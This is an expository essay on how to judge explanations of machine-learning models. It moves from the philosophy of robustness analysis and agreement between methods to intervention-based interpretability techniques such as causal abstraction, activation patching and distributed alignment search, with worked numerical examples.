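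Agreement between methods looks like better evidence than the stability of one method, because every run of a method relies on the same assumptions, and a second method might not share them. Hancox-Li's case for robustness depended on this. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) traces the idea to Aristotle, who valued having more than one explanation of a phenomenon. Philosophers of science still argue about when such agreement is good evidence.

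### Independent lies

The best-known statement of the idea comes from population biology. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations, which nobody could solve, so biologists simplify. But then they can't be sure whether a result comes from the biology or the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* links the phrase to old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.

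One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Levins derived it from one model with two habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that added simple genetics.

Another example shows how agreement can mislead. Two quite different models implied that species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. Levins rejected this result as fragile, because in both models a high breeding rate also made overcrowded populations crash faster, which nobody had intended. A small change to the simpler model reverses the result. Let $x$ be the population, $r$ the breeding rate, $K$ the number of animals the habitat can support and $p$ the rate at which predators remove them:

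$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K - x)}{K} - px$$

The population settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which goes up as the breeding rate goes up.

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) quotes Wimsatt's requirement that the different routes to a result be at least partly independent. Researchers who presume independence on weak evidence risk what Wimsatt called "illusory robustness" or pseudo-robustness.

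The earlier arithmetic for three methods compared independent errors with entirely shared ones, but errors can also be partly shared. In the table, each method picks which of two features mattered more and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. In the mixed case, a shared fault makes all three methods wrong 10 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases each is independently wrong about 22 per cent of the time.

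| Errors | All three wrong | All three agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 37% | 93% |
| Partly shared | 11% | 53% | 79% |
| Entirely shared | 30% | 100% | 70% |

If all errors are shared, three methods are no better than one. If some errors are shared and others are independent, adding methods soon makes their agreement less convincing. The chance that the methods are right is 42 per cent when ten agree and 6 per cent when twenty agree. Ten methods that each err 22 per cent of the time would rarely be unanimous if their errors were independent, so their unanimity suggests that something is misleading them all.

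### Whether the lies are independent

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models could not be independent. As Houkes and colleagues explain, rival models of the same thing are not logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. They are not statistically independent either, because they share a biological assumption. If one model gives a result, the next is more likely to give it too. Orzack and Sober concluded that agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" rather than anything about the world.

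Houkes and colleagues use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate a related problem. In the model, simulated residents on a checkerboard mildly prefer neighbours like themselves. Suppose versions of the model that differ in how far residents can see all give the same result. One of those versions must be the correct model of a real city for their agreement to show that the result is true of that city. If they are all unrealistic in some way that matters, their agreement proves little.

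In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had treated a process of investigation as if it were a fixed set of objects. Levins still held that an inference is more reliable when several models support it, and said that this had once seemed too obvious to need an argument. But greater reliability is not certainty, and Levins had not offered a method that guarantees the truth.

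Michael Weisberg gave a more precise reply in 2006. Weisberg proposed that modellers look for the structure that the agreeing models share and then state a conditional: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, the result follows. Agreement supports the conditional, but showing that a real system has the structure takes other evidence.

Weisberg's distinction is useful for attributions. In the earlier risk score, $10 - 2x_1 + 3x_2$, $x_1$ is years of credit history and $x_2$ is missed payments. For the applicant with no credit history and one missed payment, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the gradient multiplied by the input all give $(0, 3)$ when the baseline is zero for both features. Their agreement supports the conditional claim that the missing credit history contributed nothing if the right comparison is with someone who also has none. It doesn't support the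 assumption that this is the right comparison. An applicant who wants to be compared with typical borrowers needs a different baseline, and the agreement between the three methods doesn't show this.

### Ruling out other explanations

Scientists often rely on agreement between methods. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) argues that they have usually been right to do so, even if the methods were never independent, and that independence is the wrong requirement.

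Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that something peculiar to that plant's pollen was the cause. But pollen from other plants jiggled too. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also jiggled, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited such experiments as evidence that invisible movements in the liquid caused the motion.

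These experiments were far from independent. Brown put both pollen and minerals in water, so if something about the water had caused an error in one experiment, it would probably have done so in the other. The mineral experiment was still a valuable test of the vital-force hypothesis because minerals, unlike pollen, aren't alive.

Schupbach turns this into a general test. The test applies when scientists have found a result in one or more ways, and both a target hypothesis $H$ and a competing hypothesis $H'$ explain the findings so far. They then look for the result in a new way, one where $H$ strongly predicts that they will find it and $H'$ strongly predicts that they won't. If they find it, $H'$ is all but eliminated and $H$ becomes more probable. The increase is larger if $H'$ was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier findings well.

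For example, give $H$ a probability of 0.5, $H'$ 0.4 and everything else 0.1. Suppose that the new result is certain if $H$ is true, impossible if $H'$ is true and has an even chance otherwise. Finding it raises the probability of $H$ to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0 + 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

If $H'$ had also made the result certain, the probability of $H$ would have risen only to $0.5/0.95$, or 0.53.

Another run on a slightly altered input can be judged the same way. A method might keep giving the same attribution for reasons other than its being true, and the table lists some of them.

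| Rival explanation | Does another noisy run rule it out? | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| An unlucky random seed | Yes | Another noisy run |
| A quirk of the model at one exact input | Usually | Another noisy run |
| An unsuitable baseline | No | A different baseline |
| A method that traces edges and ignores the weights | No | Randomising the weights |
| A program that attaches scores to the wrong features | No | A separately written program |

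The noisy run rules out the first two rivals because they predict that the attribution will change. The other three predict that it will stay much the same, as does the hypothesis that the attribution is true, so their likelihood ratios against that hypothesis are close to 1. But a single run with a new baseline could be very informative, even if the method is otherwise identical.

### When the methods can't all be right

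Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of cases like Brownian motion but denies that it covers many comparisons of scientific models. Moving molecules would explain why Brown saw particles jiggle. But suppose two simulations imply that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2°C. The real climate's sensitivity can't by itself explain the simulations' results. The hypothesis being tested has to be that the climate is this sensitive and that both simulations are adequate for detecting it, for reasons other than luck.

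Suppose the simulations represent clouds in incompatible ways. A scientist might think at most one of them can be adequate, which gives the target hypothesis a probability of zero. Or the scientist might think the difference has no effect on the result, in which case no rival hypothesis predicts that the second simulation will disagree with the first. One of Schupbach's conditions fails either way, and Harris concludes that one must also fail for a scientist who doesn't know which situation applies.

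That conclusion seems too quick. Scientists usually test a difference because they are unsure whether it matters. A scientist who is unsure can give some probability to the hypothesis that both simulations are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the first simulation's clouds produced the result. The second simulation then discriminates between these hypotheses, as Schupbach requires.

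Harris argues more persuasively that agreement can be good evidence when the sources can't all be right. Say a detective knows that exactly one of five people witnessed a murder, but not which one. There are four equally likely suspects, and everyone except the witness guesses at random. As the five people name the same suspect one after another, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 25 per cent to 40, 55, 70, 85 and finally 100 per cent. It rises because the witness is more likely to be among those who have spoken, so the detective doesn't need to explain why they agree.

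In a second room, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. After hearing from one, the detective learns nothing by questioning the rest.

Attribution methods can use different baselines, and perhaps only one baseline suits the applicant's question. If methods with many different baselines all identify the missed payment, a method with the right baseline is probably among them, so their agreement supports that answer. But the set may not include such a method. Harris raises a similar worry about collections of climate models, which may leave out an important part of the range of possibilities.

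### What agreement adds

Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, defends the more modest claim that agreement raises the probability of a conclusion without necessarily making it high. Under Lehtinen's two rules, modellers should become more confident that an assumption is needed for a result when they derive the result from a new combination of assumptions that includes it, and less confident when they derive the result without it.

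A classic model of predators and their prey implies that a poison affecting both species will increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators. The original derivation assumed that the prey couldn't hide. Modellers later got the same result for prey that could, which showed that the result didn't depend on this assumption and strengthened the case that the interaction between the species was responsible. The new derivation would have added almost no support if everyone had already known that hiding made no difference. Other false assumptions that the models share could still be producing the result.

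Lehtinen thinks Schupbach's account covers only trivial cases of this kind. Lehtinen argues that if the new result is nearly certain given the target hypothesis $H$, modellers must already have believed that the changed assumption was irrelevant. But a result that is certain if $H$ is true can still be in serious doubt when $H$ itself is in doubt. In the numerical example above, the new result had a probability of only 0.55 before anyone looked for it.

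The second rule also applies to the randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation maps persisted when the final layer's learned weights were randomised, and this stability counted against them as explanations.

Lehtinen also distinguishes repeating an experiment, which can be informative, from repeating a derivation, which can't, because the same assumptions always lead to the same result. Among attribution methods, running LIME again with new random copies of the input is like repeating an experiment and may expose random error, while computing a gradient again on the same input is like repeating a derivation.

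### How independent attribution methods are

Some attribution methods have to agree, like the people in the second room. If a linear model multiplies feature $i$ by $\beta_i$, and $b_i$ is that feature's baseline value, then integrated gradients and Shapley values with that baseline both give

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - b_i)$$

With a baseline of zero, multiplying the gradient by the input is the same calculation as the other two methods, so all three gave $(0, 3)$ for the applicant with no credit history.

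The same thing can happen in a neural network. If a ReLU network adds no constants at any layer, doubling all its inputs doubles the value of every unit and flips none of the switches. The gradient is therefore the same all the way along a straight line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the input, so

$$x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

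The right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by the input. A network of this kind can compute the lender's other model, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and both methods give $(1.01, 0)$ for the applicant with warning scores of $(1.01, 1.00)$.

Most networks add constants, and then the two methods can differ. Both still use the network's gradients, as SmoothGrad does, so a fault in the program that computes gradients could affect all three. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so its agreement would help rule out that fault. But if LIME switches features off by setting them to zero, it shares the zero baseline with the others and can't rule out a problem with that baseline. Whether two methods are independent enough therefore depends on which error one is worried about.

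Methods from the same family can also disagree, even about which network has the more stable explanations. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ did so in the chest X-ray experiments of Elangovan and Ting, whose position paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The two methods disagreed even though all three networks were extremely accurate, with an AUC above 99 per cent, so they almost always gave a higher score to a positive case than to a negative one.

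Elangovan and Ting want researchers to check stability claims with several attribution methods or state that the claims apply to only one. They also want companies to name the attribution method when they apply for regulatory approval. These rules are sensible for stability claims, but even if every method ranked InceptionV3 first for stability, the explanations of its diagnoses could still be wrong.

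Researchers had already noticed that attribution methods often disagree when Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues drew attention to this "disagreement problem" in 2022. They found that popular methods often explained the same prediction differently, and that practitioners often used ad hoc rules to choose between the explanations.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The gradient and the Shapley values of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ differ because the gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in each input, while the Shapley values divide the output's change from a baseline among the inputs.

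### Requiring both stability and agreement

If neither stability nor agreement is enough alone, one could require both. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) does this with two criteria. Explanatory robustness is agreement between methods that have the same goal. Explanation-method robustness is a property of a single method and includes stability. Both criteria also require explanations to differ when the cases differ.

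In the table, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two cases, each an input with its output. $X$ and $\hat{X}$ are the explanations from two methods, and $\varphi$ converts the second method's explanations into a form comparable with the first's. The distance between explanations is $d$, and the distance between cases is $d'$. The other Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context.

| Criterion | Alike when they should be | Different when they should be |
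|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | $d(X(z_i), \varphi(\hat{X}(z_i))) < \varepsilon$ | If $d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma$, then $d(X(z_i), \varphi(\hat{X}(z_j))) > \epsilon$ |
| Explanation-method robustness | If $d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon$, then $d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta$ | If $d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon'$, then $d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > \delta'$ |

The requirement in the right-hand column improves on ordinary stability tests. It excludes a method that gives the fixed answer $(1, 0)$ for every input, and a version that compares models also excludes edge detectors. Schuster and Boge point out that without it, a stable method might give the same explanation for two nearly identical images that the model classifies differently, which would hide a weakness in the model.

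Schuster and Boge count an explanation as robust only when several methods each pass the test of explanation-method robustness and also agree with one another. They argue that neither criterion is enough alone. Several methods might agree by chance or because they share a fault, so each should first pass the test separately. But methods that each pass can still contradict one another, and then nobody has grounds to trust any of them.

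They acknowledge that an explanation can pass both tests for consistency without being correct, and leave it to future experiments to find out how closely consistency and correctness are related. But their claim that explanations that fail either test "cannot be considered reliable" is too strong.

The constant gradient of $3x_1 - 2x_2$ describes the model perfectly, but it fails the requirement that very different inputs get different explanations. Schuster and Boge weaken this requirement to allow occasional exceptions, but here every such pair of inputs is an exception. They would also let users relax it further for known exceptions, which requires some prior knowledge of the correct explanation. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations, because it switches from one variable to the other between the lender's two nearly identical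 applicants.

The requirement that methods have the same goal is also ambiguous. If it means only that they explain the same prediction, then the gradient and the Shapley values should agree, but both are correct even when they don't. If it means that they measure exactly the same quantity, their agreement mainly shows that the calculations are correct, which is useful but doesn't show whether the quantity answers the user's question.

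A false explanation can also pass both tests. Suppose the lender correctly computes Shapley values and integrated gradients for $3x_1 - 2x_2$ with the same baseline, but its software reads the column names in the wrong order and gives each feature the other's attribution. The two methods still agree exactly. Since swapping doesn't change the distances, the swapped explanations pass all four conditions whenever the correct ones do. The lender could find the mistake by changing one feature and checking how the model's score changes.

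## Testing an explanation by intervening on the model

The lender can catch its mistake by altering a single application. Suppose the model is $3x_1 - 2x_2$, both features average zero, and an applicant has the values $(1, 1)$. The correct attribution is $(3, -2)$, but the software reports $(-2, 3)$. Resetting $x_1$ to its average lowers the score from 1 to −2. This fall of 3 matches the correct attribution, whereas the swapped one implies a rise of 2.

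A stability test would also alter the application, but only to check whether the explanation stays the same. An intervention test checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. The infidelity measure summarises many such tests on the input. The fixed answer $(1, 0)$ passes every stability test but fails some intervention tests, because the correct predictions differ between models.

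Researchers can intervene inside a network too, since they can read and overwrite every number it computes.

### Two accounts of one hidden unit

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A hidden unit $h$ in the network might hold $a + b$, with $c$ added afterward, or it might hold $b + c$, with $a$ added afterward. Both hypotheses fit every output, because the total is the same either way.

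An attribution to the inputs can't show which hypothesis is correct, because the gradient is $(1, 1, 1)$ for every input under either one. The attribution is perfectly stable, and it is also true, since raising any of the digits by 1 raises the total by 1.

An interchange intervention can test the explanation by replacing an internal value with the value it has on another input. For example, we can run the network on the base input $(1, 2, 3)$ but overwrite $h$ with its value from the source input $(4, 5, 7)$.

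| Hypothesis | Value of $h$ from the source | What the network adds from the base | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ holds $a + b$ | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| $h$ holds $b + c$ | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Some choices of source do not distinguish the two hypotheses. With $(4, 5, 6)$, the source in Geiger and colleagues' illustration, both predict 12. The predictions match whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount between the two inputs. If researchers draw all the digits at random, this happens in 6.7 per cent of pairs.

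In this toy network, one could just look at $h$. In a real network, a value may be spread across many neurons in an unknown code, so researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it. Geiger and colleagues show that a probe can find a value the network doesn't use. Their example has three hidden units, which hold $a + b$, $a + b + c$ and $c$, but the output uses only the middle one. A probe will find $a + b$ in the first unit even though that unit doesn't affect the output. If the network used that unit, an interchange intervention on it would change the output for $(1, 2, 3)$ from 6 to 12, but the output stays at 6.

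Attributions to internal units have a different weakness. In another of their examples, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by computing 3 + 4 in one unit and 5 + 2 in another. Integrated gradients give each unit a score of 7. Both scores are correct, but they don't show that the units combine different inputs.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from other variables. "Add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" is a causal model with one intermediate variable, $a + b$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

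$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ takes $i$ to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its state has to give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

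This condition alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of neurons.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions for which they give the same output, in the definition used by *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). For a set $D$ of pairs of base inputs $x$ and source inputs $x'$,

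$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x, x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N_{h \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{v \leftarrow x'}(x)\right]$$

where $N_{h \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the network's output on $x$ with $h$ taken from $x'$, and $A_{v \leftarrow x'}(x)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap of its variable $v$. If $h$ really holds $a + b$, that hypothesis scores 1 on random pairs of digits, and the hypothesis that it holds $b + c$ scores 0.067.

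In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one contradicts the other. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on the language model BERT was 88.5 per cent accurate, compared with 46.3 per cent for a simpler network. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed a logical algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, while the simpler network showed no such structure. This result is more informative than a list of important words because it suggests how the better network combined the words.

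### Removing, patching and scrubbing

The simplest intervention test is to ablate input features, as the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics do. This can show that the output depended on a feature, at least relative to whatever replaced it, but not how the model used that feature.

A problem arises when the altered input is unlike anything the model saw in training. Suppose a lender's two warning scores were equal for every past borrower, and its model is

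$$f(x) = x_1 + 5\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

Every past borrower got a risk score of $x_1$ because the second term was zero. For an applicant with scores of $(1, 1)$, ablating $x_2$ by setting it to zero raises the risk score from 1 to 6. This correctly describes the model's output for $(1, 0)$, but it makes $x_2$ look five times as important as the applicant's entire original risk score.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with an average colour. They then train a new network on the altered images and measure how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, the altered test images resemble its training data. The researchers compare the result with removing pixels at random, which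 reduces accuracy surprisingly little. With 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs removed at random, a retrained network was still about 64 per cent accurate, compared with about 77 per cent for intact photographs.

ROAR tests whether the remaining features contain enough information for a new model to do the task, but the new model may use different features from the original. Suppose the lender's model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Removing $x_1$ and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new model would use $x_2$. ROAR would then give no credit to the true explanation, "only $x_1$ matters".

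Activation patching tests an explanation by changing activations inside the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher stores one component's activation on this prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

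Patching and interchange interventions are the same operation, but people tend to use patching to find important components and interchange interventions to test claims about what components hold. In the addition network, patching $h$ from $(4, 5, 7)$ changes the output from 6 to either 12 or 13. Either result shows that $h$ affects the output, but we have to compare the result with the two predictions to learn what $h$ holds.

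Causal scrubbing swaps in values that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as testing hypotheses through resampling that preserves behaviour. Suppose $h$ holds $a + b$, but a researcher thinks it holds $b + c$. The inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(8, 1, 4)$ both give $b + c = 5$. If the researcher were right, running the model on the first input with $h$ taken from the second would leave the output at 6. But $h$ is 9 on the second input, so the output becomes 12.

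The scrubbing procedure also replaces the value of every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with that part's value on a random input, so it tests what an explanation leaves out as well as what it includes. But a hypothesis that treats every input as unique always passes, because the only swap it permits is replacing an activation with itself. Passing is better evidence if the hypothesis permits many swaps.

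### Internal states the network never reaches

Patching gives the rest of the network less unusual inputs than ablation does, because it inserts only values that the component takes on real inputs. But the combination of values can still be one that never occurs normally. For example, with $h$ taken from $(4, 5, 7)$, the addition network has $h = 9$ while $a$ and $b$ are still 1 and 2. This is harmless if the rest of the network doesn't use $a$ and $b$, but if some later part compares $h$ with them, the intervention may trigger behaviour unrelated to addition.

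*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and pernicious departures from a network's usual states. A departure is harmless if it changes only directions that have no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. An intervention that produces an unusual state can therefore still be valid, but researchers have to check which pathways it activated.

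### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose a model returns the larger of an applicant's two warning scores as the risk. If both scores are 1, setting either one alone to 0 leaves the risk at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Testing one score at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

Networks can also compensate for damage as it happens. For example, a network might have a main unit $p = x$, a backup unit $q = \text{ReLU}(x - p)$ and an output of $p + q$. When $x = 1$, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the main unit produces the whole output. But setting $p$ to 0 raises $q$ to 1, and the output stays the same. Repeating this ablation on similar inputs gives the same misleading result, because the backup takes over each time.

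In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found behaviour in large language models that researchers call self-repair. As Makelov and colleagues describe it, some later components are normally dormant but become active when researchers ablate an earlier one. Patching can therefore miss components the model ordinarily uses.

One remedy is to hold the later parts fixed. If a researcher holds $q$ at 0 while ablating $p$, the output falls from 1 to 0, which correctly measures the direct contribution of $p$. For ordinary redundancy, researchers can remove several parts at once. Both remedies work best when someone already suspects which parts can replace each other, because a network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Ablation is therefore better at showing that a part matters than at showing that it doesn't.

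### One unit, several scores

The effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. In the table, $h$ holds $a + b$, the input is $(1, 2, 3)$ and the normal output is 6.

| Replacement for $h = 3$ | New value of $h$ | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average over all digits | 9 | 12 | +6 |
| Value from $(0, 1, 7)$ | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Value from $(2, 1, 7)$ | 3 | 6 | 0 |

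Miller and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 for circuits, whose faithfulness scores can change with the kind of ablation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, cite their work as evidence that results can be sensitive to the choice of perturbation. They write the patching score of a component as

$$S = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

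where $Y$ is the model's output measure and $M(x)$ is the component's activation on input $x$. The score depends on the second input, $x'$, as well as on the component, so it isn't a fixed property of the component.

All four results in the table are correct, so researchers should choose the replacement that fits their claim. To test whether $h$ matters, they should use a replacement with a different value of $a + b$. To test whether $h$ holds only $a + b$, they should also try $(2, 1, 7)$, which should change nothing if the claim is true. Reporting "the effect of removing $h$" is not informative without stating the replacement, just as a zero attribution for credit history meant little without its baseline.

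### Interventions that create a variable

Researchers often don't know how a network encodes a variable, so they search for the encoding. In distributed alignment search, they train a map, usually a rotation, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the variable. They swap those coordinates between inputs and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Training adjusts the map until these interventions give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

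Makelov and colleagues found that this search can produce an illusion. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the components of the two activations along $v$. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $u$ and $w$. The activation is $(1, 0)$ for A and $(-1, 0)$ for B, and the model's output is simply $w$. The coordinate $u$ distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The coordinate $w$ could change the output but is the same for both inputs.

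| Direction patched from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ alone | $(1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $w$ alone | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| Halfway between $u$ and $w$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 |

The model does not use the difference between inputs A and B, and its normal output is 0 for both. Patching along the halfway direction changes the output as if the model did use that difference, because the patch uses the information in $u$ to move the activation along $w$.

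Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a language model that had to finish sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a coat to" with the right name. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did encode the positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. Their results are a reason to supplement patching with such experiments rather than abandon it.

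Wu and colleagues correctly replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that moves along those directions isn't necessarily misleading. Suppose the activations were $(1, 1)$ for A and $(-1, -1)$ for B. The halfway direction would then hold a difference that the model uses, even though the output ignores $u$. Patching $w$ alone distinguishes the two cases, because it changes the output to 1 here but had no effect in the table.

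According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues also argued that the explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the model. This may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't show how the model reached its output without the patch, which is what faithfulness concerns.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that the search can link any direction that separates two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that controls an output, so the problem can arise even without a direction that the model ignores. They trained a map for the language model Pythia-1B under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model had no reason to follow one.

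Their second case is more worrying, because other researchers had thought the variable plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers using rotations had failed to find a "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but Sutter and colleagues found one with a slightly more flexible linear map. Swapping it changed the model's answers by 10, as expected. But when they deleted its two dimensions, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide a larger role. But they could also make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, so its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way.

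### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to variables is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem requires that the possible inputs are countable, each layer gives every input a different activation, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

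Roughly, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation. The map can then arrange the coordinates so that each swap gives an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The interventions succeed because the map is complex, whether or not the network computes anything like the algorithm.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. With non-linear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on the name-completion task for Pythia language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. It was over 80 per cent for a small untrained network on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both differing. But for an algorithm that began by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues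 attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Their accuracy followed the language model's real progress during training more closely, although it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. But the intervention doesn't test whether it does, and a linear map can also mislead, as it did with the carry variable.

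In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every one of them explains its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. A child who failed with arrows must have been using some narrower method.

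This reply fits one of Sutter and colleagues' results well. The learned map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. But their other maps generalised to new examples of the same kind, even for random networks. Testing on held-out data is therefore not strict enough, and researchers need inputs that differ in a way that should not matter under the algorithm.

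### Several explanations that pass

More than one explanation can pass strict tests, even for a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. Larger networks had more explanations, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks in this set of experiments had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve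 the problem.

More than one interpretation can fit the same unit. Suppose a unit holds the sum of two binary inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both interpretations fit every value the unit takes, and a later part of the network might use either distinction or both.

Some of the 85 circuits are probably weak rivals, because Méloux and colleagues tested each one with the rest of the network removed. A circuit that can compute XOR alone may not be the one that computes it in the full network. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it excludes, which would rule out some circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed tests that intervened on the whole network.

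Méloux and colleagues consider that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control the model. Many of the explanations they found may also be compatible descriptions at different levels of detail, but they deliberately counted ones that proposed different algorithms or different locations for the same behaviour. If someone claims to have found the model's actual algorithm, a rival explanation that passes the same tests is a reason to doubt the claim. The researchers also caution that their networks were tiny and that the problem might not arise in the same way in large language models. However, a larger network for recognising handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

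### How much more an intervention can show

Suppose a researcher studying the addition network starts with even odds that $h$ holds $a + b$ or $b + c$, and it actually holds $a + b$. The stable attribution $(1, 1, 1)$ leaves those odds unchanged. Swapping $h$ between a random pair of inputs gives the false hypothesis a 0.067 chance of predicting the right output. One successful prediction by the true hypothesis raises its probability to 0.94, and two independent ones raise it above 0.99. If the researcher chooses a pair for which the hypotheses predict different outputs, such as $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 5, 7)$, one swap can settle the question.

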